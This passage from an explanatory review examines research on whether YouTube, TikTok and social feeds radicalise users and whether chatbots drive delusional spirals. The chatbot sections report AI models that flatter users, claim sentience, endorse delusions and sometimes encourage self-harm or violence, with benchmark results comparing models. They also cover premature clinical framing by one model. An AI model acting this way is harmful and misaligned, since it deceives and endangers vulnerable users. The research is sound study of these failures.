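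Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people did, but only when they chose videos for themselves. The difference disappeared when users followed a fixed rule for choosing, so the mild echo chamber came mostly from their own clicks. The current video's slant strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations and mattered much more than the user's politics. The influence of earlier videos faded after about two videos.

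The range of recommendations narrowed as people kept clicking, but the recommendations did not become steadily more extreme. Both Democrats and Republicans drifted towards moderately conservative videos, which is a kind of bias, but not the one Tufekci described.

An average can hide a minority here as well. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, an earlier account of the project by the same team, covers 527 people who followed a fixed rule for 20 clicks. Fourteen of them, about 3%, ended up with recommendations that were both very uniform and further from the centre than 95% of recommendations in the study. That cut-off is relative, so it doesn't show how extreme the videos were. The participants were also volunteers in a single session, and 20 clicks would not reveal a pathway that takes months to develop.

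### Why the methods disagree

Suppose YouTube shows two men the same ten recommendations, one of them extreme. The first man always clicks the extreme one, and the second never does. Their browsing records would show that one watches only extreme videos and the other watches none, but not that YouTube offered both the same list. An audit that clicks at random would find one extreme video in ten and would miss the difference between the men.

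An audit measures what the system recommends, but it removes the user's choice and so can't show who would follow the recommendations. Browsing records include that choice but don't show what the system recommended. With these limits in mind, many of the results are consistent. YouTube tends to recommend more of whatever is playing, which explains why Haroon's heavily trained bots received partisan videos and why Chen's extremist viewers saw so many extremist recommendations. Most people never start from such videos, so they rarely see any. The findings still conflict on direction. Haroon and colleagues found recommendations becoming more radical for viewers on the right, while the study using counterfactual bots found them more moderate than what the viewers themselves chose. Both findings could be true for different viewing histories, since a bot that watches only partisan videos for 50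 minutes may get different recommendations from one that replays a real person's mix.

The dates of the studies matter as much as their methods, because YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline material. Chen's and Brown's participants used the site in 2020, and the counterfactual bots replayed histories from 2021 and 2022. Tufekci's experiment, Chaslot's program and Caleb Cain's conversion all came before the change. For those earlier years, researchers have comments, browsing records and the recommendations YouTube gave to viewers with no watch history. Nobody outside the company recorded, on any scale, what it recommended to real people with watch histories.

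Nobody has therefore properly tested the earlier accusation, and a reassuring result from 2020 can't show that the 2016 system was harmless. The earlier system's effects may even partly explain the 2020 result. If YouTube had already led the most receptive viewers to extremist channels by 2019, they would have been subscribers by 2020, and researchers would have found few people still being drawn in. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but nobody has shown that it happened, and the imperfect browsing records from 2016 to 2019 give it little support.

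### Misogyny on TikTok

A study of TikTok seems to point the other way. For *Normalizing toxicity* (2025), Regehr, Shaughnessy and colleagues set up four accounts to imitate young people with particular interests and vulnerabilities. They reported that misogynistic content rose from 13% to 56% of videos after five days.

The researchers first interviewed ten young people who had engaged with misogynistic material online, and built four user profiles from the interviews. One user was lonely, one was interested in mental health and neurodiversity, one wanted fitness and dating advice, and one was already angry and fatalistic. In August and September 2023, a researcher spent an hour a day for seven days on each profile's account. If a video fitted the profile, the researcher watched it to the end and saved the link. The researcher never searched, liked or commented. The team then classified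 the saved videos from days two, five and seven.

The percentages therefore appear to describe only the videos the researcher had selected, not everything TikTok showed. If 100 out of 300 videos fitted the profile on the fifth day, 56% would mean 56 misogynistic videos, or 19% of the feed. The profiles also explain part of the result, because the lonely one included an interest in "male victimhood" and the angry one an interest in the "black pill", the belief that women choose men by looks and that an unattractive man has no hope. Misogyny rose most on these two accounts. On the other two, softer material about "how women think" later replaced openly misogynistic videos.

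The study had no comparison account that watched videos at random, or that began with the same interests but skipped anything hostile to women. Without one, nobody can separate TikTok's contribution from the researcher's. The researcher also gave TikTok no age or other personal details for the accounts, so it isn't known whether the system would treat an account identified as a teenager's the same way.

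Still, the selection is partly realistic, because a lonely boy would also linger on videos that seemed to be about him. The study makes it plausible that an hour a day of watching, without any searching, is enough for TikTok to fill a feed with one theme. One of the interviewees described something similar on YouTube, which recommended him a black-pill video. He had never come across the idea before, and he said finding it felt "just like being saved". He also said he had related to the message a lot while growing up, so both the recommendation and his earlier unhappiness seem to have played a part.

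Adapting the counterfactual-bot experiment to TikTok, with accounts that replay real teenagers' histories, would settle much more. It would also reach an audience that the YouTube studies mostly miss because they relied on desktop computers. Most young men do use YouTube, however. ISD's *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026) puts the share at 88% among American men aged 18 to 29.

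### Conspiracy videos

Most of these studies place videos on a left-right political scale, and many conspiracy theories have no fixed position on it. A viewer could move from doubting the moon landing to believing in reptilian rulers without any change in the political score of the videos they watch. Ledwich and Zaitsev did give conspiracy channels their own label, but their crawler still had no watch history.

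*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) covers conspiracy videos separately and tracks YouTube's promotion of them over time. Repeated measurements can show whether what the site promotes has changed, but not who watches it. Other audits have used trained accounts. Summarising those from after 2019, Chen and colleagues write that watching misinformation still led to recommendations of similar videos on some topics, although such videos were a small share of recommendations overall. Haroon and colleagues add that the audits found less misinformation in recommendations about COVID-19 vaccines than on other topics. They also write that in one audit, bots could undo the effect of watching misinformation by watching videos that debunked it.

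This resembles the political results in that the system responds to what a person has just watched, which can help or harm the viewer. The harm is a bigger concern for someone with a growing private suspicion than for the average viewer, because that person will seek out the first few videos about it.

### Language models as rankers

A platform could also let a language model order its recommendations. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), using lists recorded by the counterfactual-bot project, which gave them 9,848 short viewing sessions from 97 people. For each session, they gave a model summaries of the last ten videos watched and of YouTube's 30 suggestions, and told it to rank the suggestions by how well they suited the viewer.

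The researchers then calculated the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one that was neither. A chance of 50% means that the order neither favours nor penalises such videos. In sessions with a right-wing history, which supplied most of the data, the results were:

| Who ordered the list | Personalisation only | With an added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 48% | – |
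| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 24% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 picked videos that resembled each viewer's history, which for some viewers included conspiracy videos. Nobody had instructed the models to promote conspiracy theories. A much simpler program that only compared texts for similarity did worse than any of the language models, at 68%. The danger therefore seems to come from close matching, which doesn't require a language model.

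The added instruction was to offer a wider range of topics and views and to move conspiratorial or extreme political videos down the list. It removed most of the models' gain in relevance, but their lists still matched the viewer's interests at least as closely as YouTube's own. It is unclear why GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently without the instruction. The model may have built-in limits, since it refused 590 of 600 explicit requests for partisan rankings.

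These figures depend on a rough classification. The two people who labelled a sample of videos agreed only moderately about which were conspiratorial or extreme, and 38% of the videos that the automatic classifier flagged had been cleared in the final human labels. YouTube's 48% also concerns only the order of 30 videos that YouTube had already selected. No viewers used the new lists, so it is unknown whether they would have clicked on the videos that the models moved up.

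Another test came closer to measuring escalation. The researchers invented viewers who had watched moderately right-wing videos on a single subject, then had the rankers order videos on that subject from across the political spectrum. For immigration and elections, the rankers tended to put far-right videos above the moderately right-wing ones that matched the viewer's history. For abortion, they tended to put the moderately right-wing videos above the far-right ones.

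## Do chatbots move conversations towards delusion?

Researchers study feeds by looking at what the system offers next. A chatbot writes its own replies, so researchers also need to look at whether the user or the chatbot introduces a false idea, and which of them then makes it grander or more frightening. If a man mentions that he keeps seeing the same number on licence plates, a chatbot could explain how easily people notice patterns, or it could tell him that he has found a code. Chat logs record both sides of such an exchange, so they are a fuller source than most of the records researchers had for YouTube.

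### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no sign of delusions.

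The team read samples of the logs and drew up a list of 28 behaviours, such as a user describing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score each message from 0 to 10 for each behaviour, with the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 or more usually counted as a match. The researchers then labelled 560 messages themselves, and the model's labels matched their majority view 78% of the time. The model was much less reliable on some behaviours, and its labels for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities matched theirs hardly more often than chance.

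Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages and attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. Every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot encouraged this by claiming to have emotions or otherwise presenting itself as sentient.

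Often, the user supplied an idea and the chatbot exaggerated its importance. One user made the odd but harmless suggestion that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy."

In chatbot cases, the AI itself often becomes the subject of the delusion, as *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) points out, whereas a QAnon video on YouTube isn't about YouTube. A user who suspects that the chatbot has become conscious can ask it, and may treat its answer as first-hand evidence.

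The median conversation had only 14 messages, but some users exchanged tens of thousands over a few months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. Users often expressed romantic interest first. When they did, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. These figures don't show whether the romantic messages kept people talking, because someone who had already fallen in love with a chatbot would have good reason to continue anyway.

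Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in another 82 messages, and the paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts.

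The sample limits what these numbers can show. Every log contains delusions because the researchers removed the logs without them. They also had no comparison group. If chatbots claim sentience just as often to heavy users who stay well, the 21.2% doesn't help explain what went wrong in these conversations. The researchers had no official diagnoses, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The study therefore describes well how bad cases unfold, but it can't show how common they are or what caused them.

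### Who influences whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same people's logs and found that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, nearly twice the users' rate. This doesn't prove that the chatbots led users towards delusion, because chatbots' replies are usually longer than users' messages and so have more room for a delusional claim.

The researchers therefore looked at the order of events. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will also be delusional, and this influence fades as the conversation goes on. They estimated how quickly it faded, and how much it added up to over whole conversations, along four routes:

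| Route of influence | Turns until the influence halves | Typical effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had a sharp but brief effect on the chatbot. This effect was at first about four and a half times as strong as the chatbot's effect on the user, but after roughly two turns the chatbot's effect was stronger. Over time, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This makes sense, because once a chatbot has told a user that he has made a great discovery, that claim becomes part of the text it continues.

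Sycophancy alone would not produce this result. If a user began to doubt his delusion, a chatbot that only flattered him would agree with his doubts, whereas one that stays consistent with its earlier replies may talk him out of them. YouTube's recommendations seem to depend on a shorter history. In the audit by Brown and colleagues, the influence of earlier videos faded after about two videos. Mehta and colleagues could still detect a rise in the chatbot's influence on itself 17 of its messages later. The two measures aren't equivalent, but the gap is large.

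Mehta and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which chatbots respond to users but do not influence them. It fitted the logs much worse. This counts against the simplest version of the view that people bring their beliefs with them, in which the chatbot only repeats those beliefs back.

It does not prove that the chatbots changed anyone's mind. A user who hasn't slept for two nights may become more delusional by the hour, whatever the chatbot writes. The labelling software also missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. If it missed a user's faint hint of an idea but caught the chatbot's fuller version, the idea would seem to have started with the chatbot. Only an experiment could settle this, and the researchers consider it unethical to induce long delusional episodes to study them.

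### A perfectly rational user

Many explanations of delusional spirals start with a weakness in the user, such as illness or gullibility. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a chatbot could mislead a user without such a weakness. Their imaginary user is Bayesian, meaning she treats her beliefs as probabilities and revises them by exactly as much as she thinks the evidence warrants. She wants to know whether a vaccine, which is in fact safe, is dangerous.

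Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately gathers some facts that bear on the question. In the simulations there are two.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. With a probability called π, it chooses whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of its facts at random and reports it truthfully.
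4. The user revises her belief.

The number π measures how sycophantic the chatbot is. The user doesn't know about it and assumes that the chatbot picks its facts at random. She uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in terms of odds:

new odds of danger = old odds × P(report if dangerous) / P(report if safe)

Suppose each fact is either an alarming or a reassuring report. If the vaccine is safe, 2 in 5 reports are alarming, and if it is dangerous, 3 in 5 are. An alarming report therefore multiplies the odds of danger by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. A user who starts out 50% sure that the vaccine is dangerous becomes 60% sure after one alarming report, 69% after two and 77% after three. To become 99% sure, she must hear twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones.

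With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1% of users would ever become 99% sure of the false belief. Only 40% of the reports a user hears are alarming, whatever she believes, so the evidence keeps moving her back towards the truth.

Now suppose the chatbot always flatters but may mention only true reports. If she says that the vaccine is dangerous, it can mention an alarming report unless both of its reports are reassuring, which gives a chance of

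1 − (3/5)² = 64%.

If she says the vaccine is safe, it mentions an alarming report only when both are alarming, a chance of (2/5)² = 16%. While she is evenly divided, these average out to 40%, the same as for the impartial chatbot. But suppose that chance gives her three alarming reports in a row, so that she is 77% sure of danger. The chance that the next report is alarming is now

0.77 × 64% + 0.23 × 16% ≈ 53%.

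Once she is more than about 71% sure of the false belief, she can expect more alarming reports than reassuring ones, so the true facts she hears tend to push her further from the truth. With these numbers, about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure of it if the conversation never ended. Most of the others would reach the truth, and sooner than with an impartial chatbot, because flattery reinforces true beliefs too. The chatbot only supports whatever the user has just said, without any plan to deceive.

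Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. A chatbot that always flattered and could invent facts led half of its simulated users to near-certainty in the false belief. Restricting it to true facts lowered that share but did not eliminate it. A chatbot that flattered in only 10% of its replies still misled significantly more users than an impartial one, whether or not it could invent facts.

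They also tried warning the user. A warned user estimates both the danger and how sycophantic the chatbot is, and discounts its reports accordingly. Far fewer warned users were misled, but moderate sycophancy still misled some of them. Heavy sycophancy combined with invented facts was less effective because users could recognise it. A chatbot limited to true facts misled warned users more often than one that invented them, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication.

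Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we shouldn't be surprised when ordinary people are too. But ordinary people can be stubborn, which may make them safer in one respect. The unwarned user in the model trusts the chatbot completely and has no friends or newspapers to consult. She also begins with the false belief at 50%. If she started at one chance in a thousand, she would need 29 more alarming reports than reassuring ones to become convinced, and she would voice the fear so rarely that the chatbot would nearly always support the truth. The model therefore explains how a chatbot can turn a serious suspicion into certainty, but not where an outlandish suspicion comes from. It also describes false belief rather than psychosis, because this user would change her mind if someone showed her better evidence.

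### A feed of true items

A feed could mislead the same user in the same way. If she lingered on true reports of side effects, the feed could respond by showing her more of them, without ever recommending a false video. It would also be more likely to find an alarming report, because it has more to choose from. A chatbot with two true reports can find an alarming one 64% of the time, whereas a feed with ten can find one 99% of the time. Removing falsehoods from either system would help, but it wouldn't stop this kind of selection.

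People are likely to read feeds and chatbots differently. A viewer may know that a feed shows her whatever she tends to watch. Someone who asks a chatbot a direct question is more likely to take the answer as a fair summary, which is the mistake that unwarned users make. On the other hand, she can ask the chatbot for the best evidence against her view, and few feeds offer anything as simple.

The chatbot's advantage over a feed is much larger when the suspicion is private. A feed doesn't carry true reports about one man's colleagues, but he can tell a chatbot that they went to lunch without him, that a door was closed and that a conversation stopped when he walked in. All of this may be true, and the chatbot can present it as evidence of a plot against him without adding any false details.

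### A woman looking for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient, Ms. A, whose case shows how hard it can be to decide whether the chatbot led the user or the user led the chatbot. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and understood how they functioned. She had never been psychotic or manic, but she had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She also described herself as prone to "magical thinking".

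She began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep while on call. She asked it some routine questions, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more and more details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

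At first ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced that he had left a digital self behind, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

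A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, speaking rapidly and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, though doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder.

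Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred and used it for a kind of therapy. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she slept little while travelling by air, and the delusions about her brother returned. She also believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic. Afterwards she planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

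Ms. A introduced the idea about her brother and asked for the magic. ChatGPT correctly warned her, then supplied material that made the idea seem possible and reassured her when she might have doubted herself. Pierre and colleagues read the logs and conclude that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role", rather than being just a passive object of her delusions, as a television might be.

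They also note that the second episode developed largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which is the main reason for doubt. Both episodes followed a loss of sleep while she was taking a stimulant, and sleep loss and stimulants can each contribute to psychosis. The chatbot may also have done harm by giving her something to do all night. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can feed a delusion as it forms, but it can't show whether she would have stayed well without the chatbot.

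### Simulated users

Other researchers, like Dohnány and colleagues, have used a language model to play the user. In 2025 the AI researcher Sam Paech published Spiral-Bench, in which the open-source model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. Safety scores differed greatly even among models available in the same year. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

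In *AI Induced Psychosis*, another test from 2025, Grok-4 played the psychotic user and graded the replies, so how it represented a psychotic person shaped both the questions and the grades.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) instead sent 15 models the same fixed script of 30 messages, one for each simulated day. The imaginary user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and his suspicions soon turn to his feeds. On day 5 he asks how likely it is that recommendation algorithms are deliberately influencing what he watches. By day 10 he asks whether someone has singled out people like him. Over the next three days he wonders whether the algorithms have also influenced his friends, co-workers and family.

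Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat these questions as signs of a mental health problem. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on day 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on day 6. On most days they also advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. GPT-4o took until day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro until day 26. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 never did. The two versions of GPT-5.1 did so on days 7 and 14, but neither ever suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot, although by then it was part of his delusion.

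Claude Haiku 4.5 was the quickest to treat the user as a clinical case, doing so on day 3, when he had mentioned a bad night spent thinking about being watched. Sterna and colleagues call this premature, since a person with a passing worry may need reassurance and a chance to test it against the facts.

Because every model received the same messages, the differences between chatbots can't be due to vulnerable people preferring some of them. But each model had only one conversation, and the user's messages were scripted in advance. If a model persuaded the user on day 5 that his feed was ordinary advertising, he would still send the suspicious message for day 6. The test therefore shows how models respond to a user's decline, but not whether they could cause or prevent it.

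### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used conversations with real users instead of an imaginary one. They took 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 people in the chat-log collection, chosen because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them. They gave newer models each conversation up to one of the user's messages, and another model scored the reply. They then took the next message from the original log, so the new replies never changed the course of the conversation.

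The table shows how often some of the models gave delusional replies, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, and how often they facilitated self-harm or violence in the conversations chosen to test for that:

| Model | Delusional replies | Facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
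| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% | 0.0% |

The original chatbots' rate is a poor baseline. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, which did much better when the researchers retested it. Some improvement was inevitable because they had selected its worst replies. The retest also left out any memory of earlier chats and any hidden instructions that the original product may have had. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4's 16% with GPT-4o's 50% in the retest, and the improvement is still large.

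Other comparisons are less encouraging. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model than GPT-4o, gave delusional replies only 32% of the time, so OpenAI's models got worse before they improved. Grok 4.20, released in 2026, did worse than GPT-4o. A low rate of delusional replies also doesn't make a model safe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had one of the lowest rates, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

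Letting a model reason before it replied made little difference. A larger Qwen model often justified its answers by treating the conversation as fiction. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive, a distinction that a user who believes the story will not notice.

The length of the conversation mattered more. After a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added. For GPT-5.4, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already given such replies. The main test used at most 20 messages, so it probably understates the risk to the heaviest users.

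A replayed conversation can also be an unfair test of a new model, because the model has to continue from replies that GPT-4o wrote. The conversation might never have reached that point if the new model had written the replies from the start. But every chatbot will sometimes make a mistake, and Mehta's results suggest that the greater danger is that the chatbot will then stick to that mistake. A replay tests whether a model can recover from mistakes already in the conversation.

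Most automated tests also reach the model through a programming interface (API), whereas ordinary users type into an app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Peter Kirgis, Zeynep Tufekci (an early critic of YouTube) and colleagues tested whether this matters. They ran 56 simulated conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half in the app and half through the API, and two people graded every turn. The results differed considerably between the two. In the app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. A company's score on an automated test may therefore not describe the product its customers use.

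### Models from late 2026

None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI tested it on difficult conversations based on real use, including some about self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only from the conversation as a whole. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the company's tests of this general kind, and improved significantly on the conversations about self-harm and violence. These tests leave out the product's additional safeguards, so the product may do better.

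A model that can piece together a danger from scattered hints should also be better at noticing a developing delusion, but this test did not involve deluded users, and it measured replies against OpenAI's own policies. The choice of test can also greatly affect how large an improvement appears. In 2025 an automated OpenAI test scored an updated GPT-5 at 92% for desired behaviour in difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that experts found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

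## Do feeds and chatbots change what people believe?

People can watch a conspiracy video or be flattered by a chatbot without changing their beliefs. To measure whether beliefs change, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds or chatbots, question them before and after, and compare the answers. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, which matters because people who watch extreme videos may have held extreme views already. Most of these experiments on feeds have found small effects or none, although one on X found a lasting shift in opinion. Chatbots have changed beliefs much more, but mainly when researchers told them to persuade. Experiments of either kind would probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

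### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023).

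Users with the chronological feed saw more political posts, more material from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. Yet over three months, their political knowledge, positions on issues and hostility towards the other party stayed about the same as those of users who kept the ranked feed.

Other teams in the project removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports that seeing fewer like-minded posts did not affect whether people believed false statements. The only significant effect of removing reshares was that people knew less about the news. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation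 or turnout.

Small effects could still matter if they add up. In the three experiments on ranking, reshares and like-minded posts, the effect on hostility between the parties was below 0.03 standard deviations (Cunningham, 2023). (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Participants had used the new feed for about a month and a half, on average, when they answered the survey. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham compares this effect with a nationwide rise in polarisation of 1.1 standard deviations. If a feed added 0.03 every month and a half and none of it faded, polarisation would rise by that much in less than five years. The effects may well fade, and Cunningham has other reasons to doubt that social media contributed so much, but he concludes that the experiments were too small to test the idea.

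*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) is the project's most direct test of whether feeds affect false beliefs. It reports an experiment that removed posts by pages, groups and websites that had repeatedly published misinformation. This cut users' exposure to these sources in their feeds by about 70% but had no measurable effect on their beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such material.

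Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, an Australian researcher who studies misinformation, describes the experiment in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). It lasted three months and involved nearly 16,000 people, half of whom got the cleaned-up feed. The ten outcomes on each platform included belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. But the typical Facebook user in the experiment lost only about three of the 250 posts they saw each day. A source also counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught. A feed could therefore exclude every source that met the experiment's definition and still contain many misleading posts.

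### Meta's emergency changes

Meta also changed Facebook's ranking during the experiments. After the election it introduced 63 temporary measures, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. The experiment by Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets had fallen by about 24%.

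Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, an equally long ranked feed therefore contained about 59. Without a 24% fall, the ranked feed would have contained

59 / 0.76 ≈ 78,

which is only 22% less than the chronological feed. This calculation probably corrects too much, since the emergency changes began about six weeks into a three-month experiment. The two teams also measured untrustworthy content differently. But Bagchi and colleagues seem right that a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage may have been temporary.

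The dispute is mostly about what Facebook showed people, and it affects each experiment's findings on belief differently. In the chronological-feed experiment, the emergency changes widened the gap between the two groups in how much untrustworthy content they saw, but even the wider gap did not measurably change attitudes. In the experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, the changes had already removed some misinformation from everyone's feed, so the researchers had less to remove, which makes their finding weaker evidence about an ordinary feed.

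### An imitation of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations, because outside researchers can't change YouTube's own recommendations. They recruited 8,883 people across four experiments, which they reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

In the first three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. They could watch up to five videos, and sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, while for others the recommendations were evenly split between the two sides.

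The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with people who got balanced lists, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But their opinions hardly moved. Only two groups shifted significantly, both in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives moved by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05.

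The fourth experiment tested something closer to a radicalisation pathway. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference to their opinions. Moderates' opinions did depend slightly on whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the method could detect a change in opinion when there was one.

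Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with people who say that algorithms polarise their users. That seems fair for the claim that recommendations quickly change the average viewer's politics. It is less fair for conspiracy theories, because the researchers avoided, for ethical reasons, subjects such as vaccine scepticism and white nationalism. Most American adults have heard arguments about guns for years, but someone new to a conspiracy theory has no settled opinion about it. Five videos is also far fewer than the nearly 4,000 Caleb Cain watched in 2016. Liu and colleagues accept that months of exposure, or an earlier version of YouTube, could have had effects they did not measure.

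### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed the order of posts on X without the company's help. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked the posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. If a political post expressed at least four of them, the extension could move it.

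The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left the feed's order unchanged for three days, then moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added them for others. Comparison groups kept their normal feed. The 1,256 people who finished rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling.

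Participants also felt about 5 points angrier and 4 points sadder, out of 100, while reading a more hostile feed. That effect had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers did not ask participants how they felt about the other party after they returned to a normal feed, so nobody knows whether their coldness toward it lasted.

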